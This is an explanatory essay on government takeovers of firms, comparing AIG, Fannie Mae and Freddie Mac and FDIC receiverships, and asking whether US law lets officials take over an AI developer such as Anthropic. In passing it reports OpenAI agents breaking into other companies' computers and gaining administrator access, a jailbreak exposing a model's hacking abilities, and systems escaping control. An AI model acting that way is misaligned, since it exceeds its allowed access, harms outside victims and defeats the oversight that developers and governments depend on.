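Wheeler ruled in June 2015, after a 37-day trial, that the government had broken the law. He found that Section 13(3) allowed the Fed to lend and charge interest but not to take a borrower's shares as payment for a loan, and that no federal law let a Federal Reserve Bank take over a private company and run it as if the government owned it. He quoted an email that one of the New York Fed's outside lawyers wrote the day after the loan, saying the government was "on thin ice and they know it".

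The government argued that AIG's board had agreed to the terms. Wheeler answered that the board had no bargaining power, because its only alternative was bankruptcy.

He awarded the shareholders nothing, however. He reasoned that without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and their shares would have been worthless, so the government had left them better off. The shareholders did lose a great deal compared with receiving the same loan without the government taking a 79.9 percent stake, but the government might well have refused to lend on those terms and was not obliged to lend at all.

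Both sides appealed, and in May 2017 the appeals court threw out the finding of illegality without deciding whether it was correct. The court held that the claim belonged to AIG, not its shareholders. When a company issues new shares too cheaply, every existing share loses value in the same proportion, and courts normally treat this as an injury to the company. Shareholders can then sue only on the company's behalf, and only if its board has wrongly refused to sue. AIG's board had refused, a lower court had accepted the refusal, and Starr had not appealed that decision.

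Delaware law, which governs AIG, makes an exception when a controlling shareholder enriches itself at the expense of the others. Prost decided that this exception did not apply, because the government was not yet a shareholder when it set the terms and its great leverage as a lender did not amount to control of the company. A third judge, Evan Wallach, would have gone further and held that section 13(3) did not prohibit the Fed from taking shares. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2018 (SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*).

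The courts have therefore never settled whether the Fed could take the stake. But the outcome suggests that a board's consent protects the government even if the board had little choice. Lawfare similarly notes that companies that formally agreed to recent government stakes are unlikely to sue. And after a rescue like AIG's, the right to sue may belong to directors whom the government's trustees helped choose.

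### Why the Fed could not do this again

Congress closed this route in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Under the revised section 13(3), the Fed can make emergency loans only through programs with "broad-based eligibility" and only with the Treasury secretary's approval. It cannot lend to insolvent borrowers (Federal Reserve Board (2015)). Regulation Tomorrow's *Federal Reserve adopts final rules implementing restricted lending authority* (2015) says that Congress eliminated the Fed's ability to lend to any one borrower.

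The Fed spelled out the limits in a 2015 rule, which it tightened after critics complained that its draft lacked meaningful definitions (Labonte and Murphy, *Federal Reserve Issues Final Rule on Emergency Lending*, 2016). Each program must be open to at least five borrowers. The Fed also counts a borrower as insolvent if it has failed to pay undisputed debts as they came due in the 90 days before the loan (SIFMA, *Federal Reserve Approves Final Rule on 13 (3) Emergency Lending*, 2015).

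A minimum of five eligible companies is low, and a determined Fed might try to design a program that only one company really needed. That would defeat the purpose of the law, and a loan negotiated with a single company over one weekend would clearly violate it. TARP, which paid for the Treasury's share of the AIG rescue, has also expired. Another rescue like AIG's would need new legislation.

### The three cases compared

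| | AIG | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Bank in FDIC receivership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Loan with a majority stake held by a trust | Conservatorship | Receivership, sometimes with a bridge bank |
| Legal basis | Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, later also TARP | Housing and Economic Recovery Act of 2008 | Federal Deposit Insurance Act |
| Trigger | Demands for cash that AIG could not meet | Mortgage losses; both boards consented | Too little capital or cash, or certain misconduct |
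| Who ran it | A chief executive chosen by the government; trustees nominated most directors | FHFA, working through the companies' managers | The FDIC, or a bridge bank's new board |
| Owners' fate | Kept tradable shares, but their portion fell to about 8 percent | Kept shares, but lost votes and, from 2012, profits | Usually lost everything |
| End date | Two years for the loan, later five; none for the stake | None | Up to five years for a bridge bank; none for the wind-up |
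| Exit | Sale of shares to the public | None by December 2026 | Sale to another bank, or liquidation |
| Years | A little over four | More than eighteen | Days to months for the business, often years for the remaining assets |

### What went with an exit

The government exited AIG by exchanging its senior claims for common stock and selling the stock. Having a stake it could sell doesn't fully explain the exit, because the Treasury also holds warrants for 79.9 percent of the common stock of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which trades too. At those companies, however, the government kept a senior claim that has continued to grow. The FDIC doesn't need shares because it sells a bank's business directly.

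Government control also ended partly because AIG could reduce what it owed. The proceeds from each business it sold paid off part of the government's claim, so everyone could see how much remained. Repaying the New York Fed freed assets that AIG could use to borrow privately. Payments by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, by contrast, never reduced their debt to the Treasury.

The government's willingness to sell is harder to test, because the sale itself is not independent evidence of it, but there is earlier evidence for AIG. The trust agreement of January 2009 already called for a plan to dispose of the stock, and in 2010 AIG's board set up a committee of outside directors to oversee repayment. Owning the company was also embarrassing. Members of Congress were furious that AIG had paid large bonuses to some of the executives involved in its difficulties, and owning an insurer gave officials few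 policy benefits to make up for this. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, by contrast, gave the government both money and influence over mortgages. The FDIC has little choice, because the law pushes it to sell.

Competitors made it easier for the government to give up control of AIG because they could buy parts of the company, as MetLife did, and serve its customers if it shrank. Most failing banks also have such competitors, but no private company could easily replace Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Even a healthy business can be too large for its obvious buyer, as the failed sale of AIA showed. AIG instead sold AIA shares on the stock market.

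Finally, hardly anyone disagreed about what AIG should become. In October 2008 it promised to concentrate on its core insurance business, and it later wound down the division that had sold the swaps. Its insurance subsidiaries kept their existing regulators, so Congress did not have to design a new system before the government could give up control. Similarly, buyers of failed banks absorb them into a business model that regulators already accept. There has been no such agreement about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which have been in conservatorship since 2008.

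These comparisons cannot show which condition matters most, because AIG and the typical failed bank had nearly all of the conditions and the mortgage companies had very few. The FDIC has closed thousands of banks, but all under one body of law that steers every case toward a sale, so together they are closer to one example than to thousands.

Other rescues support the same conclusion, but only weakly. Lawfare lists the FDIC's majority stake in the bank Continental Illinois in 1984, the government's holding in General Motors after the 2008 crisis, and its warrants in airlines during the pandemic. It says the government generally planned to hold such stakes only until the crisis had passed. But these companies also had private competitors and a familiar business to return to.

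Luck also played a part. The Treasury sold its AIG shares while financial markets were recovering, and it made a profit partly because the share price rose again after 2011. If the price had kept falling, officials would have had to either accept a large public loss or wait, possibly for years.

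## Could the US government place an AI developer in conservatorship or receivership today?

As of December 2026, no federal agency has the power to appoint a conservator or receiver for an AI developer. A judge could appoint one, but only if a creditor, a shareholder or a government lawyer brought the right kind of case. The appointee would answer to the court, not the president.

Federal officials have other powers over developers and used them on Anthropic twice in 2026. They cut the company out of military contracting, and they issued an order that led it to withdraw its two most advanced models. Neither action gave the government control of the company.

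### Where the financial laws stop

Each law that lets an agency take over a financial firm covers only certain companies. The FDIC's usual powers cover only insured banks and savings institutions, and FHFA's cover only Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Home Loan Banks. Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act covers other financial companies, but an AI developer would not get enough of its revenue from financial activities to qualify.

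A developer that bought a bank would come partly under bank law, but if the bank failed, the FDIC would take over only the bank. The developer's researchers, contracts and model weights would stay outside the receivership, as Silicon Valley Bank's parent company did when it went through an ordinary bankruptcy.

The Bank Service Company Act lets bank regulators examine a company that does work such as data processing for a bank, as if the bank were doing the work itself. Regulators could probably use the Act to inspect a developer whose models handled a bank's accounts, but it would not let them replace the developer's managers.

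The Federal Reserve could not repeat the AIG rescue either, because Congress has since limited its emergency loans to programs open to many borrowers.

### Seizure without Congress

A president who tried to take over a developer without a statute would face *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court's 1952 decision on President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, and Truman feared that the armed forces would run short of weapons. On April 8, 1952, he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the United States. The seizure closely resembled a conservatorship, since the owners kept their shares and the government expected to leave when the labor dispute ended.

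The Court ruled against Truman on June 2 by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black's opinion held that a president's order must rest on an act of Congress or the Constitution. No statute authorized the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to allow seizures in labor disputes. The president's command of the armed forces did not entitle him to seize private property at home to keep factories working.

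Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's wishes. He put the steel seizure in the weakest category because Congress had provided other ways to deal with strikes.

A president's lawyers could argue that an AI emergency belongs in the uncertain middle, since Congress has never voted on a takeover of an AI developer. They could add that a system attacking computers across the country is more like a military threat than a wage dispute. But Congress has written detailed takeover laws for banks, mortgage companies and other financial firms and has not extended them to anyone else. For a seizure lasting months, that seems the stronger argument. If officials took over a data center for a day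 to stop an attack in progress, a court might be more tolerant, or the takeover might end before it could rule.

The steel companies got their mills back after the Court ruled, eight weeks after the seizure. The government could copy a developer's model weights in less time than that.

### Two old seizure statutes

Black noted that two statutes did allow the government to take property under conditions the government admitted it had not met. One was the Defense Production Act of 1950, but Congress let its seizure powers lapse in 1953.

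The other, the Selective Service Act of 1948, is still law. It lets the president order goods for the armed forces from any company able to produce them, if Congress has authorized the purchase exclusively for military use. If the company refuses, or won't supply the goods at a reasonable price, the president may take possession of its plant and run it to fill the order, but must pay fair compensation. A separate statute on industrial mobilization gives a similar power over plants that can make weapons or military supplies, but only in wartime or when war is imminent.

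These provisions are probably the closest thing to a federal power to take over an AI developer, but they are poorly suited to that use. Congress wrote them for plants, mines and materials, so a court would have to decide whether a trained model counts as an article that a plant produces, and whether a data center rented from Amazon counts as the developer's plant. The government's case would be stronger for a model built only for defense agencies than for a commercial chatbot. Officials would also be limited to running the plant to fill military orders, which would not help if the developer had run out of money or lost control of a system.

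### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The day after the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein published *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), which explains what the act can still do without its seizure powers.

| Power | What the president can do | Earlier use | Possible use on an AI developer |
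|---|---|---|---|
| Priority (Title I) | Put government orders ahead of other customers' | Routine defense purchases, including software | Faster access to a model on the usual terms |
| Compelled contracts (Title I) | Make a capable company accept an order | Largely untested | Sale of an existing model to an agency the developer had refused |
| Allocation (Title I) | Control how materials, services and facilities are shared out, and on what conditions | Metals in the Korean War, medical supplies in the pandemic | Perhaps moving compute to government work, or dropping limits on use |
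| Funding (Title III) | Pay to expand production | Oil refining in 2026 | Chips or data centers |
| Information (Title VII) | Require companies to report | President Biden's rules on AI training, since rescinded | Reports on safety tests and the protection of model weights |

Some federal agencies think the government can demand something that a company doesn't already sell. James Baker, a former military appeals judge, disagrees and argues that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant that. The Commerce Department's rules generally let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise. Under the major questions doctrine, courts have also come to expect clear authorization from Congress before the executive branch exercises a power of great economic or political importance.

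Suppose the government demanded a model without the developer's contractual limits on its use. Officials could argue that this was the same product on different terms, while the developer could argue that it had never offered an unrestricted version. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power slightly favors the government. Officials would have a much weaker case if they ordered a developer to retrain a model to remove its safeguards, because the result would look like a new product. That order might also violate the First Amendment if training a model counts as expressing a view, which courts have not settled.

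Even on the government's reading, the Defense Production Act does not authorize most of what a conservator does, such as removing managers, suspending shareholders' votes, renegotiating debts or selling the business. The act is also mainly a tool for increasing production, whereas a government facing a dangerous AI system would want to curb its development. The president might use the act's allocation power to divert compute from a risky training run, but that would require a very broad reading of the power.

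The threat of an order can matter more than the order itself. A company that refuses to comply risks criminal penalties, so Rozenshtein expects that it would obey under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order, which can take days. Many companies would rather negotiate than go through that process.

The DPA's main powers were due to expire at the end of September 2026, but new awards since then suggest that Congress extended the Act. On October 8 the administration announced up to $150 million of new Title III money for oil refineries (Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026)), and later that month it put DPA money into a natural gas pipeline, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). The awards are weaker evidence about Title I, because Congress can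 renew the titles separately. If Title I did lapse, the president has lost the power to make companies accept orders.

### Routes through the courts

If a developer ran out of money, bankruptcy would be the simplest route to a court-appointed manager. The company could file for bankruptcy itself, or three creditors with undisputed claims could force it into bankruptcy if it was not paying its debts. The judge could order that a trustee replace the existing managers because of fraud, dishonesty, incompetence or gross mismanagement. The US Trustee, a Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, can ask for this, and must do so if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the current managers of fraud. But the federal government could not start the process against a developer that paid its bills, however dangerous its systems were.

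Delaware law offers something closer to conservatorship. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and the state's Court of Chancery can appoint a custodian, even for a solvent company, when the directors or shareholders are hopelessly divided. A custodian normally has to keep the business going. In 2015 the court appointed one for TransPerfect, a profitable, growing translation company whose two founders could not agree on how to run it, and ordered him to sell the company. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the order in 2017, and one of the founders bought the company the next year.

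But only a shareholder can ask for a custodian on these grounds, and only a shareholder or creditor can ask the court for a receiver when a company is insolvent. The federal government would qualify as a shareholder if it took the 5 percent stakes that OpenAI has reportedly proposed, though it would still have to show deadlock or insolvency.

Delaware's attorney general can also ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a corporation's charter if the corporation abuses its powers, and the court can then appoint a receiver to wind the company up. Courts treat this as a last resort against companies that persistently break the law. It would suit a developer set up as a criminal enterprise, but hardly one that had made a dangerous mistake.

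Federal regulators can also ask a judge to appoint a receiver. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does this regularly in fraud cases. In 2009, it did so for the companies of Allen Stanford, a financier who had sold investors billions of dollars of worthless certificates of deposit. The receiver's job was to find money and return it to victims. If Anthropic misled the investors who bought its shares in November 2026, the SEC could sue, but a judge would be much more likely to fine a company with real customers and products, or change its board, than to put it in receivership.

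The state attorneys general have more power over OpenAI, because a charity controls it. In October 2025, OpenAI reorganized its business as a for-profit company. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, allowed the reorganization on conditions. Under those conditions, a safety committee of the foundation kept the power to halt a model's release, and the company's directors had to consider OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' profits, on safety questions.

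If the foundation's directors betrayed its charitable purpose, an attorney general could sue, and a court could remove them or order them to comply. New foundation directors could then replace the company's board. In principle, a state could change who runs OpenAI this way without taking any shares. But the process would be slow, and the state would have to prove a breach of duty, which a serious accident alone would not establish. States have no similar power over Anthropic because no charity controls it.

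None of these procedures guarantees that outside control will be brief. In 2006 a receiver appointed by a federal judge took over medical care in California's state prisons, after the judge found that an inmate was dying needlessly about once a week. The receiver began returning individual prisons to the state in 2015, but the receivership was still in force nearly twenty years after it began. The judge had no stake in the prisons and a fairly clear goal, adequate medical care. But the receivership had no deadline, so it would end only when the court was satisfied that the improvements would last.

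### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

The threat to use the DPA came out of a contract negotiation. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms barred them from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Department of War asked for Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but refused to drop those two.

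On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to agree by 5 p.m. on February 27. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or he might use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to the armed forces and the second that it was essential to them.

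Anthropic refused. Shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and the department formally designated it a supply chain risk in early March.

The ban on contractors was potentially the most damaging part. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* that Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic's computing, are also military contractors. Anthropic could not operate without them. Endrias and Rozenshtein described the policy as close to the beginning of a partial nationalization. The comparison seems wrong in one respect, because the government gained no shares and no say in Anthropic's management. The ban could also have destroyed the company, whereas a conservator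 would have had to preserve it.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to bring two lawsuits. It won the one in California on August 27. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond before acting. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo that officials wrote after the public announcements. Two days after writing that Anthropic was a threat, the official responsible emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

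Anthropic drew on *Youngstown* to argue that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin ruled for the government on this claim, holding that Anthropic had done too little to show that the order exceeded his constitutional authority. She noted that a claim that a president exceeded a statute is not automatically a constitutional claim. *Youngstown* may therefore protect companies less than its fame suggests, at least against orders about what the government buys.

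Although she found unconstitutional retaliation, her injunction covered FHFA only as an agency, not as conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The government had argued that the 2008 housing law barred courts from restraining the conservator, and Anthropic had not answered the argument.

Anthropic lost the other case on September 25, when the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions through Claude's training, so the department could reasonably worry that a critical defense system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American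 company that was open about its safety restrictions.

The courts reached different outcomes partly because they applied different statutes. The D.C. Circuit majority read the statute in the California case as requiring a bad motive and the other as not requiring one, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. The D.C. Circuit found that the government excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. That is plausible for the decision to stop buying Claude, but it does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the military. Lin's account fits the facts better on that point.

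In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. It contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court also accepted that the department could tell Anthropic its reasons after acting. A developer that challenged a wartime takeover could expect similar reluctance to intervene.

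On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). In the meantime, contractors have to follow the surviving designation despite the win in California (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*).

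### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the government used an export control directive to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) attributes the directive to the Commerce Department. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's statement in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. This fits US export rules, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country.

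Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown.

Anthropic had 90 minutes to act, according to sources in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*. Amazon had told officials about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that could expose Fable's hacking abilities. It took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was already involved because large banks planned to use Mythos. Amazon had little reason to raise a false alarm, since it is both an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers. Still, this is an odd way to regulate, because the warning reached the government through whichever official happened to know about the product.

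Anthropic said that the government had given it no specifics about the security concern, and it called the order to suspend access to Fable 5 a possible "misunderstanding" (Defensemirror.com's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026)). It also said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out by Congress in law.

A court challenge would have been difficult because the 2018 law on export controls exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary rules for judicial review of agencies. Anthropic, which used those rules successfully in California, could still have brought constitutional claims.

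The episode kept Anthropic out of the market only briefly. On September 1 it released a successor, Fable 5.1 (9to5Mac, 2026, *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here*). By late August the government was also discussing working with the company on Mythos in sensitive areas, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

The June order was far quicker than any takeover procedure in US law. Even under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act, the judge's review alone can take 24 hours. Officials also needed no money or new managers, because Anthropic's engineers did the work.

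The export order also worked because the models ran on servers where Anthropic could turn them off. An export order cannot recall a model whose weights are already public, or stop copies of a system that has broken into other companies' computers, as OpenAI's agents did the following month. Inside Anthropic, the order barred foreign employees who might have helped fix the flaw from using either model, but American employees could presumably keep using both. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Axios that unreleased models can be misused internally or leak, and that the government should assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter.

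The June case is good evidence that a government does not need a conservator when a company can end the threat by switching off a product. It is much weaker evidence about emergencies that take weeks of work inside the company, or in which the managers refuse to cooperate.

The order's weakness was that almost nobody outside the government could judge it, because officials did not have to publish their evidence. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research firm FAR.AI, told Axios that things felt "very ad hoc". A formal takeover law would at least require the government to state its grounds to a court, but officials who already have a faster tool with fewer conditions may not want such a law.

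### Bills and the White House accord

Congress has considered nationalization mainly as something to study. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to submit advanced models to a testing program at the Department of Energy. The department would also send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with options, possibly including nationalization, for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence. The bill would not give anyone the power to take over a company, but it might create a group of officials who understand the models, which any future conservator would need.

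Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would not create an emergency power either, since it works through a tax on stock.

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, the president and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "superintelligence". The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). Trump described the accord as morally binding, but it has no legal force.

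An auditor might find a serious problem earlier than officials would, which could make an emergency takeover less necessary. But if a company ignored its auditor, the government would still have only the export orders, procurement bans and lawsuits it had before the accord.

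## What would a conservator have to keep running at an AI developer?

Suppose Congress has given a federal agency the powers over AI developers that FHFA has over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and the agency appoints a conservator for one developer. Anthropic is the best guide to what the conservator would find, because it had to publish its finances before it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

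An AI developer's value lies mostly in its product, which rivals can overtake within months, and its employees, who can resign at any time. Most of a failed bank's value, by contrast, lies in loans that borrowers keep repaying whoever is in charge. A conservator at an AI developer would have to move about as fast as the FDIC does with a failed bank, but without a buyer ready to take over within days.

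### The first weekend

A conservator's first job would be to keep the model weights from being stolen. FDIC staff take custody of a bank's records on the evening it closes, but a thief would gain little by copying a loan file, because the borrower would still owe the money to the bank. Copying the weights would give a thief the model itself. Anthropic warned investors that foreign states or its own insiders might try to gain access to its models, and that bad actors might apply for jobs there under false identities, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The weekend of a takeover would be a good time to attempt a theft, because the security staff would be taking orders from people they had never met.

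Copies of the weights may also sit outside the company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Claude, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), so the conservator would need to know which of their servers, if any, hold the weights. The conservator would then list every account that can reach the weights, block bulk copying, and require two people to approve any exception. Checking the employees would not be enough, because some of those accounts belong to software, and in July 2026 OpenAI's models gained administrator access to some of the company's own systems.

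Locking everyone out would be a mistake, because engineers who restart failed servers use some of the same accounts, and the service could go down by Saturday night. The conservator would have to trust the developer's security team to say which accounts matter. The FDIC also depends on a bank's staff, but it has usually spent weeks preparing, and banks keep broadly similar records. By Sunday the conservator would also have the access needed to copy the weights for the government.

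Keeping the models available to customers is probably the easiest part of the takeover weekend, because the servers already run them and nothing has to change. The equivalent at a bank is opening the branches on Monday. But depositors stay calm because the FDIC guarantees their money, and a developer's customers have no such guarantee. Customers who fear an interruption or a slow decline in the product can leave easily, and many pay only for what they use. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's fixed computing bills with customers who can leave at any time.

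When a customer leaves an AI developer, the developer loses revenue but still has most of its bills, whereas a depositor who leaves a bank also reduces what the bank owes. The largest customers matter most, and there are few enough that the conservator could call all of them by Monday night. About 250 customers each brought Anthropic at least $10 million in the year to September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). More than half of the customers spending at least $100,000 a year used both Anthropic's platform for developers and one of its own applications, which makes leaving more work. A promise to keep the current models running at current prices for six months might discourage customers from leaving, somewhat as deposit insurance discourages withdrawals, if they believed that someone would pay for it.

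The conservator would also have to decide whether to let training runs continue. The closest equivalent at a bank is new lending, which a bridge bank can cut back while it relies on income from existing loans. A developer cannot rely on income from its existing models for long. A weekend's pause would do little harm, though, because engineers regularly save copies of a partly trained model and can restart from the latest one.

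The chips cost the same whether or not they are training a model, but a conservator who stopped a training run could use at least some of them to serve customers. Anthropic manages its chips as a single pool and moves them to wherever they are most productive, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 it had more demand than it could serve and bought $5 billion of short-term computing at well above its usual price, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Using the chips from a stopped run could avoid some of those purchases.

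If the developer had run out of money, it would make sense to leave its training runs going unless they needed chips that paying customers wanted. If one of its systems had escaped control, the conservator should stop that run and any similar ones until the engineers could explain what had happened. A developer can survive such a delay. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off training a powerful new model over security concerns, and it still had the largest share sale on record. But Anthropic chose that delay itself, and its rivals may have paused too. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Anthropic thinks slowing AI development only makes sense if the whole industry does it. A conservator at one company would be imposing the kind of slowdown that Anthropic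 does not want to make alone.

### The first month

By the second week, the conservator would be dealing with suppliers. As of early November 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. That included about $161 billion to Broadcom for equipment leases, about $121 billion to Google, up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX's AI unit, and about $110 billion to Amazon. About $70 billion of the $895 billion was due within twelve months.

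A law on AI developers could copy the FDIC's powers to hold a failed bank's suppliers to their contracts, but those powers would not cover every contract. Either side could end SpaceX's agreement with Anthropic on 90 days' notice, according to PitchBook (2026), a financial data company. That clause does not require insolvency or a breach, so a rule modeled on the FDIC's might not block its use.

PitchBook estimated that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, at a time when its agreement with SpaceX was worth $1.25 billion a month. By October the companies had expanded the agreement, and Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). If the expanded agreement kept the same clause, the move would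 probably cost much more.

Anthropic's computing suppliers would probably stay as long as the conservator paid the bills, but ask for better terms. Suppliers normally want to keep a paying customer, and Amazon and Google also own part of Anthropic. But Amazon, Google and SpaceX also sell models that compete with Claude, and in late 2026 all three could probably have resold the same capacity for more than Anthropic's long-term contracts paid them. In a glut, the contracts would be priced above the market, and the conservator would want the FDIC's power to cancel them.

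Licenses could be another obstacle. In *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues explain that a bankrupt company often cannot transfer a copyright or patent license without the licensor's consent, and that bankruptcy does not expand the company's rights over its training data. The paper excludes companies that both build and run their own models. Such a developer is better placed because it owns its weights, but it too may have trained them on licensed data. This is a fairly strong argument for starting with a conservatorship, because the contracts stay with the same company. A receiver who moved the business to a successor would need a power like the FDIC's to transfer contracts without consent.

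Safety monitoring would need people as well as software. Developers use automated filters to catch misuse, but NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported that Anthropic told investors users could get around such filters and someone could switch them off by accident. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using the company's coding tool against about 30 targets worldwide. Someone has to notice such an attack, work out what is happening, and warn the victims. Others have to monitor what the developer's own models do inside its systems.

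A bank in conservatorship still has an outside supervisor whose examiners know what to look for. As of December 2026, no US agency examined AI developers in the same way, so if the monitoring team quit, the conservator could not borrow replacements from the government. Any staff the conservator brought in would need time to learn the systems, and until they did, a takeover meant to improve safety could leave the models less safe than before.

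The conservator would also have to keep the rest of the staff. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. A takeover would suspend its unusual governance structure. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust of financially disinterested trustees elects most of the board, and a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Some employees presumably joined because they trusted those people. When FHFA took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, it replaced both chief executives and the staff stayed at work. The conservator of an AI developer could not count on its staff to stay.

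### Does coercion empty the company?

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, Hallard makes the most detailed case that an AI developer depends on keeping its research staff. He worked for a few years on the technical side of a leading developer, and he argues that there is no fixed recipe for building the best models. Results depend on the unwritten judgment of a few hundred people who know which experiments to trust, and California's ban on non-compete agreements lets them change employers whenever they like. Many are already rich, so they care more about the mission and the work than about another million dollars.

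He then imagines a government forcing a developer to remove a model's safeguards. The staff comply, but they stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves, and the job takes twice as long as usual. Within a month, three or four important people leave. He expects senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended, to go first, because they have strong convictions and can afford to. Managers reorganize the teams, which slows everyone else.

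Investors see that employees are leaving and that the government might take the company's technology, so they offer less for its shares. The developer has promised to buy far more computing than it can afford without new money, so the government steps in with guarantees. In return it wants board seats, reports and classified work, which foreign employees may not qualify to do. Development slows further. Employees' shares lose value, so those who joined for the money leave as well, and customers notice that the product is falling behind. By the end, the government controls a company that no longer makes leading models.

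Hallard calls this a thought experiment and says he invented the details. Each step is plausible, but the steps depend on one another, and some looked weaker by late 2026 than when he wrote. He described developers as far from profitable and dependent on raising more money. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 and had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of the third quarter. A fall in its share price would hurt its employees, but it could keep paying its suppliers for some time.

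Anthropic's dispute with the government also partly tested the theory. The government cut the company out of military contracting and in June ordered it to restrict its best models. Even so, its revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to about $17 billion in the third, and investors bought its shares in November. Growth slowed in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz blames that mainly on weaker models and stronger competition. So political pressure does not automatically start the decline that Hallard describes. But Anthropic's managers and staff were apparently on the same side, and officials never ran any part of the company.

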